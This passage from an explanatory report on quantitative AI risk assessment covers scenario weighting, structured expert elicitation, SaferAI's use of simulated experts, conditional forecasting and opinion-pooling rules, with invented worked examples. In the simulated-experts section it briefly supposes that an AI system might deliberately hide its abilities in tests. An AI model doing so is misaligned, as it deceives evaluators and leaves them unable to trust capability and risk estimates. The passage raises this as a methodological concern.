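The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were moving towards agreement that the field should keep several risk models instead of building one that does everything, partly because different questions need different model structures. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a risk limit needs a model that is clear around that limit, while a company choosing among safeguards needs one that represents how each safeguard would prevent harm.

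The other reason is uncertainty about the structure itself. Jackson and colleagues propose ensembles, in which analysts run several risk models with somewhat different assumptions and compare or average the results. They point to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than unweighted ensembles. But weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the next day's weather, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so the method's success in meteorology is a weak reason to trust its weights here.

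Comparing the results of different risk models is useful even without good weights. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when risk models with different assumptions give similar estimates, and that large differences show which assumptions matter most. But agreement is weak evidence if the risk models share a mistake. If two teams ignore the correlations between an AI system's abilities, their estimates may be close together and both too low.

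Decision-makers may also manage without an agreed total, because Jackson and colleagues note that risk models with different damage estimates can still produce the same ranking of interventions. In the invented comparison below, the total risk is 0.5% under one risk model and 12% under the other.

| Measure (invented) | Reduction in the 0.5% model | Reduction in the 12% model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the AI system | 0.20 points | 5 points |
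| Monitor its users | 0.10 points | 3 points |
| Require an outside test | 0.25 points | 2 points |

Restricting access is better than monitoring in both risk models, so the choice between those two doesn't depend on the weights. The outside test is better than restricting access in the low-risk model but worse in the high-risk one. The test reduces risk more on average only if the analyst gives the low-risk model more than 98% of the weight. Few people could justify being that sure, so restricting access is the better choice here for almost anyone who wants the largest average reduction in risk.

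This works because the test's advantage in the low-risk model is only 0.05 points, while its disadvantage in the high-risk model is 3 points. The high-risk model therefore effectively determines the ranking. If it exaggerates the benefit of restricting access, the ranking will reflect that error, so that model deserves the closest scrutiny, even from an analyst who thinks it is probably wrong.

### Publishing conditional risks without weights

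An analyst can report the risk under each scenario separately, without combining them, when readers will know which scenario holds before they have to act. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to accelerate, given several hypothetical test results (METR, 2025). Once a real AI system gets one of those results, a reader can use the matching forecast without needing the earlier probability of that result.

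Weights can also mislead when readers help determine which scenario happens. A government deciding whether to require outside safety tests needs to compare the risk with and without them. The 2.35% in the invented example already includes the analyst's guess about whether governments will require the tests, so a minister who used it to decide would be relying on a prediction of their own decision. Publishing the estimate might also make it wrong, if it alarmed governments into requiring the tests.

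Sometimes the weights are too uncertain to publish only a single total. In the invented example, the total is 2.35%, but it could be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.3% if reasonable people could put anything from 5% to 40% on fast progress with weak safeguards, with the other weights adjusted in proportion.

Some scenarios are very detailed stories, such as AI 2027, which follows one path from existing AI systems to ones that improve themselves. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, supporters say such stories force critics to name the steps they find implausible, while sceptics answer that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The probability that events will match every detail of such a story is close to zero, so a weight makes sense only for the broader class of futures it illustrates, and somebody has to define that class first.

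If an analyst leaves out the weights, readers who want a single number will supply their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four broad classes of scenario for AI progress by 2030, developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the first, progress stalls, and the report describes all four as plausible. Some readers will take this to mean a 25% chance for each, but "plausible" could equally describe a probability of 5% or 60%. In the invented example, a reader who gave the three background scenarios equal weight would get a total of 3.7%, more than 1.5 times the analyst's own figure. An analyst without weights can at least warn readers that the scenarios are not equally likely.

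A regulator that must compare the total risk with a legal limit before anyone knows which scenario applies will usually need weights, or at least a range for them. Planning without weights is possible but requires a different decision rule.

Withholding weights is harder to justify for risk models than for background scenarios. Readers can watch the news to see whether progress is fast, but they can't observe which risk model is right, and most know less about the models than the analyst does. An analyst who publishes both 0.1% and 2% should therefore say which figure seems more credible and why. An analyst who has no view should report the whole range from 0.1% to 2%, though the risk could still lie outside it if both models are wrong.

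## Asking experts for conditional probabilities

When data on past events can't provide a scenario weight or a conditional risk, the analyst has to ask experts. A structured procedure for doing this is called an elicitation. The structure matters because two experts who both answer "10%" may have had different situations in mind, and one who answers "1%" may have misread the question.

### Wording the condition

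In the invented example, asking how likely the catastrophe is "under fast progress and weak safeguards" would leave each expert to decide what "fast" and "weak" mean. It would be better to spell out the condition: "Suppose that by the end of 2030 an AI system can do a month of a software engineer's work without help, and that at least one country where companies build such systems does not require an outside safety test before release. You know nothing else about how the world has changed." The last sentence means that the expert should average over everything the condition leaves open, such as whether companies release their models' weights.

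For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The estimate rose to 1.5% given several hypothetical AI capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Anyone can later check whether an AI system has passed such a test.

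Precise wording doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one of the risk modellers reported that experts often interpret even questions about very narrow steps differently. The analyst can check for this by asking each expert to describe, in two or three sentences, the world they have in mind before they give a number.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI followed a procedure called IDEA, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets it out in five steps:

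1. The analyst recruits a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the problem alone and gives a private, anonymous first estimate.
3. The analyst combines the estimates and gives the experts feedback on them.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the analyst combines these.

Experts in biology or computer security may have little practice with probabilities, so they need some training first. Murray and colleagues gave their experts forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises. In a typical calibration exercise, people answer factual questions with ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer, then see how often they were right. Someone whose ranges contain the answer only half the time learns to widen them.

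For each quantity, the experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The analyst can then convert the ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert thinks that between 50 and 200 criminal groups would attempt an attack, with a best guess of 100 and 60% confidence. A rough conversion to 90% confidence multiplies the distances from the best guess by 90/60, which gives a range of 25 to 250.

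The best guess also needs interpreting, because people tend to report the most likely value instead of the average. If the damage from an attack could be anything from $0.1 million to $20 million and is most likely $1 million, a common formula puts the average at

(0.1 + 4 × 1 + 20) / 6 = $4 million.

An analyst who treated the best guess as the average would understate the expected damage by three-quarters.

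The discussion helps separate misunderstandings from real disagreements. Suppose one expert puts the invented catastrophe at 1% under weak safeguards and another puts it at 40%. They may discover that the first expert thought the period ended in 2030. If that expert then moves to 8% and the other stays at 40%, the remaining gap is probably a real disagreement, and the written reasons should show what it is about.

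Other protocols differ mainly in how the experts communicate and who produces the final answer. In a classic Delphi study, such as the 272-expert study by Saeri and colleagues, the experts never meet. This protects them from pressure by senior colleagues but makes misunderstandings harder to clear up. In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, experts start with private judgements, then meet and agree on a single probability distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. The result is easy to use, but it can hide disagreement, and a persuasive expert can influence it too much. In IDEA, the experts talk to each other but give separate final answers.

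Soares, Colson and colleagues, in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare these three protocols and two others for use in healthcare. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, written for conservation researchers, credits IDEA with improving the accuracy of expert judgements. It is harder to know whether IDEA improves judgements about AI catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to compare with the experts' answers.

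### SaferAI's nine experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each made the 50 sets of estimates for the ransom scenario twice, the second time after an online workshop led by superforecasters. Each set had four numbers, so each expert gave about 400 numbers, along with written reasons. To limit the work, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

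Only about one in five of those invited took part, and people willing to spend weeks on such a task may be more likely to hold particular views about AI. Nine people are also too few to represent a field.

Murray and colleagues tested whether experts who disagreed with the group were appropriately uncertain. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened as the guesses moved further from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so this pattern was much stronger for some experts than for others.

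An expert with special knowledge can be right to hold a narrow range far from everyone else's, so a low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence. A high correlation can also arise without any self-doubt. If someone always gives a range from half to double their best guess, larger guesses automatically have wider ranges and also tend to be further from the average. Murray and colleagues also note that the whole group could be far from the truth.

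The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities did not. This may partly reflect real uncertainty about what more capable AI systems could do. But probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart the answers can be.

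Two experts gave answers that looked like mistakes. One gave a value only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had ignored the baseline. The other gave the same estimate for all five benchmark tasks, as if the AI system's capability made no difference. A facilitator can look for such answers after the first round and ask about them before the second.

Experts who are shown a baseline may stay too close to it. Murray and colleagues tested this on one expert by falsifying three of the twelve baseline probabilities he was reviewing, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and he knew the field well. Experts have much less to compare a probability with when it concerns AI systems that don't exist yet.

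### Simulated experts

SaferAI turned to simulated experts for its other eight scenarios because it could not find enough people with the right knowledge. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for this approach. Language models are trained on academic papers and threat reports, so they may have absorbed enough knowledge to give useful probabilities, particularly when they receive the same evidence as human experts. They can also produce thousands of estimates cheaply and repeat the exercise quickly whenever the threat changes.

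In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, which may mean that the five invented personalities were too similar. A second round of estimates didn't improve the results, perhaps because experts who all draw on the same training have little to learn from one another.

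The simulated experts sometimes estimated that an AI system able to solve a harder task would increase a risk factor less than one able to solve only an easier task. These answers were inconsistent, because the instructions stated that a system that could solve a task could also solve every easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have depended on how relevant each task seemed to the attack, or that they may have ranked the tasks incorrectly. The human experts' overall results rose steadily with task difficulty, but these experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have prompted them to give rising numbers.

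Another objection is that the method is circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts, and its own Cybench score helped define the "best AI systems" of late 2025, so SaferAI was in effect asking an AI system how dangerous a system of about its own ability would be. If its training had misled it about what such systems can do, all five simulated experts would share the error. A system that deliberately hid its abilities in tests might also understate what criminals could do with them, in which case both the benchmark score and the risk estimate would be too low.

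The instructions reduce this problem somewhat, because they described a hypothetical AI system by the hardest task it could solve rather than asking Claude about itself. Using systems from several companies would also help, although they learn from many of the same texts. Agreement with human experts doesn't answer the objection, since a language model could reproduce the experts' published opinions, including their mistakes. A better test would use questions whose answers the analyst knows but the system's training data doesn't contain. Until somebody has done this for these quantities, simulated estimates are more useful for finding the inputs that matter most than for replacing human judgement on them.

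### Choosing which conditions to ask about

Experts have limited time, so an analyst should ask about conditions that would change the estimate. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such conditions. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. The interviewee then named events that would significantly change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event.

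The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with definite answers. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems would take away people's access to some basic part of civic life. Any of several events would count, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

They ranked the questions by value of information. In decision theory, this term usually means how much a piece of information is expected to improve a decision. McCaslin and colleagues used it for how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change their estimate of the final outcome. A simple version for a condition C and a harm H is

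P(C) × |P(H | C) − P(H)| + P(not C) × |P(H | not C) − P(H)|.

In the invented example, fast progress has a probability of 50%, and the risk is 4.6% if progress is fast, 0.1% if it is slow and 2.35% overall. Learning the speed of progress would change the risk estimate by an average of 2.25 percentage points. Suppose another event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 50%. If it didn't happen, the risk would fall only to 1.87%, so learning whether it happened would change the estimate by an average of 0.95 points. It is therefore more useful to ask experts about the speed of progress, even though the rare event would be far more alarming.

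Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and the risk of extinction with and without it. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among those with dates between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

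The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because people often choose platform questions because they find them interesting, not because the answers would help predict extinction. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectively, scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. All eight judges were also relatively sceptical about AI risk. Experts seemed to learn more from questions about whether AI systems share human goals, while superforecasters cared more about concrete harms, so a panel of worried experts might have ranked the questions differently.

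### Observing a condition or bringing it about

A conditional probability is the probability someone should assign to an outcome after learning that a condition holds. This can differ from the probability that the outcome would occur if somebody made the condition hold. Experts can confuse the two, especially when the condition is a policy.

Suppose governments are more likely to pass an AI safety law if AI turns out to be dangerous, and the law halves the risk wherever it passes:

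| Kind of world (invented) | Probability | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Safer | 70% | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |

The law passes in 38% of worlds, and 63% of those are dangerous. The risk given that the law has passed is therefore

(0.24 × 5% + 0.14 × 0.5%) / 0.38 = 3.3%,

compared with 1.9% given that it hasn't. Someone who learns that the law has passed should become more worried, because the news suggests that the world is dangerous. But a minister who compared 3.3% with 1.9% would wrongly conclude that the law increases the risk. If the government passed it regardless of the kind of world, the risk would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.85%, and if the government blocked it, the risk would be 3.7%.

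Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(H | law) and the second as P(H | do(law)). Experts need to know which one the analyst wants. For the first, the question could begin, "Suppose you learn in 2031 that the law has passed," and for the second, "Suppose the government passes the law tomorrow for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is." The biosecurity survey's conditions included both capabilities and mitigations. Most people would read a test result as something they observe and a mitigation as something a government does, but an expert could also take a strict new rule as a sign that something had gone badly wrong.

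*Conditional Trees* contains a real case where the difference may matter. The experts' answers implied that extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems took away people's access to parts of civic life by 2030. This surprised Will Aldred, who was commenting on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute. He thought such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting, and he couldn't see why the first effect should clearly outweigh the second. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may have expected this kind of event to provoke little reaction or be hard to recover from. In another of its studies, a group of participants worried about AI, many of them the same people, thought extinction would be less likely after AI had killed many people or caused great damage, mostly because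 this would frighten governments into acting, as Aldred had suggested.

### Answers that contradict one another

The analyst should check each expert's answers for consistency, because a panel's average can look reasonable even when individual members contradict themselves. In the basic test, the analyst asks each expert for the probability of the condition, the risk if it holds, the risk if it doesn't, and the overall risk. The first three answers determine the fourth through the law of total probability.

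Suppose an expert gives fast progress a 50% chance and puts the risk at 4.6% if progress is fast and 0.1% if it is slow. The overall risk should then be 2.35%. If the expert says 3.5%, the analyst can work out what probability of fast progress would justify it:

(3.5% − 0.1%) / (4.6% − 0.1%) = 76%.

The analyst can then ask whether the expert really thinks fast progress is that likely. If not, one of the other answers has to change. The expert should choose which, because the analyst doesn't know where the mistake is.

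A quicker test needs only three answers: the probability of a condition, the risk if it holds, and the overall risk. The overall risk can't be lower than the product of the first two. An expert who gives an event a 10% chance and thinks it would make the risk 20% can't consistently put the overall risk below 2%. Other tests compare two events where one includes the other. For example, a catastrophe by 2035 must be at least as likely as one by 2030.

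These tests work best if the questions are far apart in the survey or asked on different days. Experts who see them together can adjust the numbers to match without thinking harder about AI. Small gaps due to rounding don't matter. Passing doesn't make the answers accurate, since someone who answers zero to every question about the probability of catastrophe is consistent.

### Percentages and "1 in N"

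Answers can also depend on how the analyst asks for the number. In a public survey connected with its long-run forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. One version asked for a percentage and the other for odds of "1 in N", but they also gave different examples of probabilities, so either difference could have caused the gap.

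A percentage scale may lead people to choose whole numbers between 1 and 99, while examples of very rare events may draw them towards tiny numbers. Experts who already have a view, and forecasters used to small probabilities, are probably less susceptible. But an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate 750-fold, so it would be unwise to assume they are immune. An analyst can test for this by asking half the panel for percentages and half for odds, with the same examples, and comparing the answers. Showing both formats together, as in "0.1%, or 1 in 1,000", may also help people notice when a number doesn't match what they believe.

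*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to ask for forecasts of quantities such as deaths or dates. The analyst can divide the possible values into bins and ask for the probability of each, or ask for quantiles, such as the year by which the respondent sees a 25% chance of AGI. The choice of bins can influence the answers, because someone with no idea may spread the probability evenly. With five levels of harm, that respondent would put 20% on the worst one, but splitting a lower level in two would reduce this to about 17%. Quantiles avoid this problem, but many people find them harder to understand.

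### Conditions that never occur

Anyone can compare an ordinary forecast with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

A conditional forecast can be checked only if its condition comes true. Suppose one expert puts the probability of the invented catastrophe at 1% under fast progress and weak safeguards, and another puts it at 40%. If every country concerned then requires outside safety tests, safeguards won't be weak, and nobody will learn which expert was closer. The three background scenarios exclude one another, so at least two of the analyst's three conditional risk estimates will never be tested.

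This also weakens the incentive to be careful. An expert who wants governments to require safety tests can exaggerate the risk of going without them, and if governments do require the tests, nobody can check that forecast. Forecasts about the effect of a policy are even harder to check, because even if a law passes, people see only what happened with it and have to judge what would have happened without it.

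Analysts can still score the probability that experts gave to the condition itself. They can also ask many conditional questions about the next year or two, so that some of the conditions come true, although skill on those questions may not carry over to questions about catastrophes. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when their questions start to resolve in 2030, researchers could ask the forecasters for the risk of extinction again and check whether their estimates have changed by as much as they predicted.

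## Combining the experts' estimates

Experts often still disagree after discussing a question and clearing up misunderstandings. An analyst who needs a single probability then has to pool their answers. Different pooling methods can give very different results when the probabilities are small.

### Averaging totals or parts

Suppose two experts answer questions about the invented catastrophe. Expert 1 gives fast progress with weak safeguards a 10% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe in that scenario at 1%. Expert 2 puts these probabilities at 50% and 40%. Neither sees any risk in the other scenarios, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Their total risk estimates are therefore 10% × 1% = 0.1% and 50% × 40% = 20%.

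The average of the two totals is 10.05%. The analyst could instead average the scenario weights (30%) and the conditional risks (20.5%) first, then multiply them, which gives only 6.15%.

The gap of 3.9 percentage points is the covariance between the scenario weights and the conditional risks, which measures how far the two tend to be high or low together. Expert 2 is 20 points above the average weight and 19.5 points above the average risk, and expert 1 is below both averages by the same amounts. For each expert, the product of the two distances is 0.2 × 0.195 = 3.9%. In general,

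average of (weight × risk) = average weight × average risk + covariance.

Averaging the parts gives a lower answer than averaging the totals whenever the experts who find a scenario most likely also find it most dangerous. This is probably common for AI, since someone who expects governments to neglect safety tests may also expect them to handle an emergency badly. Averaging the parts can also give an answer that is too high. If the two experts swapped their scenario weights, their totals would be 0.5% and 4%, which average 2.25%, but averaging the parts would still give 6.15%.

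Pooling the parts first sometimes makes sense. If expert 1 specializes in regulation and expert 2 in weapons, the analyst may want to take the scenario weight mainly from expert 1 and the conditional risk mainly from expert 2. The method is harder to defend when each expert's answers come from a single view of how AI will develop. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, study a version of this method for cases where some events are basic and others derive from them.

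### Drawing every input from one expert

Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation to find the distribution of damage in SaferAI's cyber risk models. A computer repeatedly drew a random value for each input and recorded the result. In each run, it picked one expert at random and drew all the inputs from that expert's ranges.

In the two-expert example, this procedure gives 0.1% half the time and 20% the other half, for an average of 10.05%. If the computer picked an expert separately for each input, it would produce 0.1%, 0.5%, 4% and 20% equally often, for an average of 6.15%. The 0.5% and 4% results match neither expert's view, since they combine one expert's scenario weight with the other's conditional risk.

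The gap between using one expert's estimates throughout and mixing estimates from different experts grows with the number of inputs. If a pessimist's estimates are four times an optimist's for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage, the pessimist's total is 256 times the optimist's. Picking one of the two at random and using all of that expert's estimates gives an average of 128.5 times the optimist's total. Picking an expert at random separately for each input gives an average of about 39 times.

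Drawing one expert at a time and using all of their answers preserves the links between those answers, but it doesn't capture correlations between that expert's uncertainties. For example, an expert may be unsure whether AI will be good at hacking. If it is, they should expect both more attackers and a higher success rate. Drawing separately from the expert's ranges for these two inputs would miss this correlation. SaferAI partly addresses the problem by conditioning both inputs on the same benchmark result.

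Every expert had the same chance of selection, so the average result gives each of them equal weight. A few very high estimates can dominate such an average. In the ransom scenario, the human experts' average total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

### The main pooling rules

Averaging the experts' probabilities for an event is a form of linear pooling:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

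Here Pᵢ(A) is expert i's probability for the event A, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are nonnegative and add up to one. The rule is easy to explain, and the analyst can apply it to one event without knowing the experts' probabilities for other events.

The median is the middle answer, or the average of the middle two. It is useful when the analyst suspects that an extreme answer is a mistake. If the highest of nine estimates rises from 20% to 90%, the mean rises by almost eight percentage points and the median stays the same. But the median also stays the same if the expert had a good reason for the change. Medians for a set of outcomes also may not add up to 100%. If three experts divide their probability among three outcomes as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70, the medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which total only 50%.

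Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. The analyst lists mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility and calculates for each outcome x

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ.

The weights again add up to one, and c is the number that makes the pooled probabilities total 100%. With equal weights, the two experts' answers give:

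| Outcome (invented) | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Geometric mean | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other scenario | 90% | 50% | 67.1% | 78.25% |
| Weak safeguards, no catastrophe | 9.9% | 30% | 17.2% | 20.10% |
| Weak safeguards, catastrophe | 0.1% | 20% | 1.4% | 1.65% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |

If the analyst lists only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, this rule amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are o = p / (1 − p), and the pooled odds are

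o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

which the analyst turns back into a probability with p = o / (1 + o). The experts' odds are 0.001 and 0.25, their geometric mean is 0.0158, and the pooled probability is 1.56%.

The answer rises from 1.56% to 1.65% only because the analyst split "no catastrophe" into two outcomes. This effect can be much larger. Suppose two other experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. One gives 89% to slow progress without a catastrophe and 1% to fast progress without one, and the other reverses those figures. The pooled probability of catastrophe is 10% with two outcomes but 34.6% with three, because the experts' disagreement about progress lowers the geometric means of both safe outcomes.

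The main advantage of geometric methods is that they are sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If expert 1 lowered their total from 0.1% to one in a million, the linear pool would barely change, while the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1.56% to 0.05%. This sensitivity is useful only if experts can tell such small probabilities apart. Because these methods multiply the estimates together, a single expert who answers zero also makes the combined estimate zero, regardless of the other answers.

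Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50%. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a motivating case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor who is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. It seems reasonable for the doctor to become more confident, yet any average of the two figures is below 97%.

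A common way to extremize is to raise the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than one. *Aggregating forecasts* describes such an estimator, and the values of *a* that best fitted the data ranged from 1.161 to 3.921. The lowest value changes the 1.56% to 0.8%, and the highest changes it to about one in 11 million. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes that would help an analyst choose a value.

The mathematician Roger Cooke's performance weights use the results of a calibration exercise to decide how much each expert counts. A calibration score measures how plausible an expert's hits and misses would be if the expert's stated confidence were accurate, and an information score rewards narrow ranges. The weights in a linear pool are then proportional to

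calibration score × information score,

with a weight of zero for anyone whose calibration is below a chosen cutoff. If expert 1 scored 0.5 × 1 and expert 2 scored 0.05 × 2, their weights would be five-sixths and one-sixth, and the pooled risk would be 3.4%. With the scores reversed, it would be 16.7%.

Weighting experts by how well they answer test questions gives more influence to those with demonstrated skill, rather than those with strong reputations. But for AI catastrophes, the questions have to come from related subjects, such as past cyberattacks, and skill in those subjects may not translate to skill in estimating AI risk.

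### Properties that conflict

By 1986, when Christian Genest and James Zidek published a review of pooling, mathematicians had proved that several attractive properties of pooling methods can't all hold at once. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) surveys these results and adds a new one. The table below assumes that no single expert gets all the weight.

| Property | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
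|---|---|---|
| If the experts agree on every probability, the pool keeps those probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event | Yes | No |
| Updating on shared evidence gives the same result before and after pooling | No | Yes |
| Events that all the experts consider independent always stay independent | No | No |

With more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule with both of the properties in the top two rows. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that it can have the updating property only if one expert gets all the weight, so an analyst who wants all three properties has to ignore the other experts.

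In the two-expert example, the order of pooling and updating affects the result of linear pooling but not of logarithmic pooling. Suppose everyone learns that progress was fast and safeguards were weak. The experts' probabilities for the catastrophe become 1% and 40%, which logarithmic pooling combines into 7.58%. Pooling before the news gave 1.65% for the catastrophe and 21.75% for weak safeguards with or without a catastrophe, and dividing the first by the second also gives 7.58%. With linear pooling, averaging the updated probabilities gives 20.5%, while updating the earlier average gives 10.05 / 30, or 33.5%.

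Dietrich and List point out that someone could exploit this difference by choosing when to reveal a piece of evidence. But there is a good reason for the 33.5%. Expert 2 thought weak safeguards five times as likely as expert 1 did, so if the analyst began by considering the two experts equally likely to be right, the news should raise expert 2's weight to five-sixths. The new average is then

1/6 × 1% + 5/6 × 40% = 33.5%.

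Averaging the updated answers equally would ignore the fact that expert 2 made the better forecast.

The loss of independence has a similar explanation. Suppose expert 1 gives each of two threat pathways a 1% chance, expert 2 gives each a 40% chance, and both consider the pathways independent. The linear pool gives each pathway a 20.5% chance and both together an 8% chance, almost twice the 4.2% that independence would imply. This is sensible if the analyst doesn't know which expert is right, because seeing one pathway happen would be evidence for expert 2 and so make the other seem more likely.

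Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence. That seems too strict when the experts represent rival views of the world and the weights are the analyst's probabilities for those views, because linear pooling then follows from the law of total probability, as averaging over risk models does. If the experts instead interpret the same evidence slightly differently, and none of them is likely to be exactly right, logarithmic pooling is easier to defend.

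Linear pooling also limits how the analyst can weight experts by subject. An expert may deserve more weight on weapons than on economics, but if the weights differ from event to event, the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%.

### Ten experts who read the same report

Whether agreement should make an analyst more confident depends on where the experts got their information. Dietrich and List compare two extreme cases. If all the experts have the same information and all answer 90%, the pooled answer should be 90%. If each has separate evidence that raised a low starting probability to 90%, the pooled answer should be higher, because the group has more evidence than any one member.

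For separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling,

P(x) = c × P₀(x) × P₁(x) × … × Pₙ(x),

in which the fixed term P₀ can correct for background knowledge that everyone shares. Suppose two experts both start from a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each sees independent evidence that raises it to 10%. Each expert's evidence has multiplied the odds by 11, from 1/99 to 1/9. Together the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 121, so the odds become 121/99 and the probability becomes 55%. If both experts had read the same report, the answer would still be 10%.

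Most panels fall between these extremes. If the experts' errors are equally large on average and every pair of experts has the same correlation r between their errors, the average of n experts is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts count for 1.8, and even a thousand would count for slightly less than two.

An analyst can't measure this correlation for catastrophes that have never happened, but can ask the experts what they relied on. Suppose eight experts estimate 10% because they relied on the same report, and two others, who used separate sources, estimate 1%. A simple average gives 8.2%. Counting the eight as one source gives 4%. The right answer is probably between these, since eight people who check a report are more likely to notice a mistake in it than one person is.

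After a group discussion, such as the one in the IDEA protocol, experts share more information. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than the same agreement in their private first answers, and there is less reason to extremize their final answers. SaferAI's five simulated experts all came from one language model, so together they may provide little more information than one would.

### Are means misleading?

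Froolow, a health economist, used a pooling method to argue that the risk from AI is much lower than most people who study it think. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in an adapted version of Carlsmith's chain. This version assumed that advanced AI would be invented and covered only AI systems that escape human control. Froolow then generated 5,000 artificial opinions, taking the probability of each step from a randomly chosen respondent.

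About half of these opinions implied a risk below 3%, while about 5% implied a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%, which became the headline figure. Froolow's main message was that "means are misleading" because a few very high estimates raise the average, even though we probably live in a world where the risk is low. When every step in a chain is necessary, one low probability is enough to make the total low.

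The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no signs of alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but an empty sky would be no surprise. The average is unhelpful in that case because people want to know the chance that any civilisations exist. For AI, each artificial opinion is already a probability of the event people are asking about. If the analyst doesn't know which opinion is right, the overall chance of the event is the average of the opinions, weighted by how likely each is to be right.

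In reply to a question about whether the respondents' answers were independent, Froolow gave figures that show where the 1.6% comes from.

| How the steps were combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from different respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Still, mixing people's answers lowered the mean by almost half, as averaging the parts did in the two-expert example. Using the geometric mean of the odds made a much larger difference, so most of the gap between 17.3% and 1.6% comes from the pooling rule and not from new information about AI.

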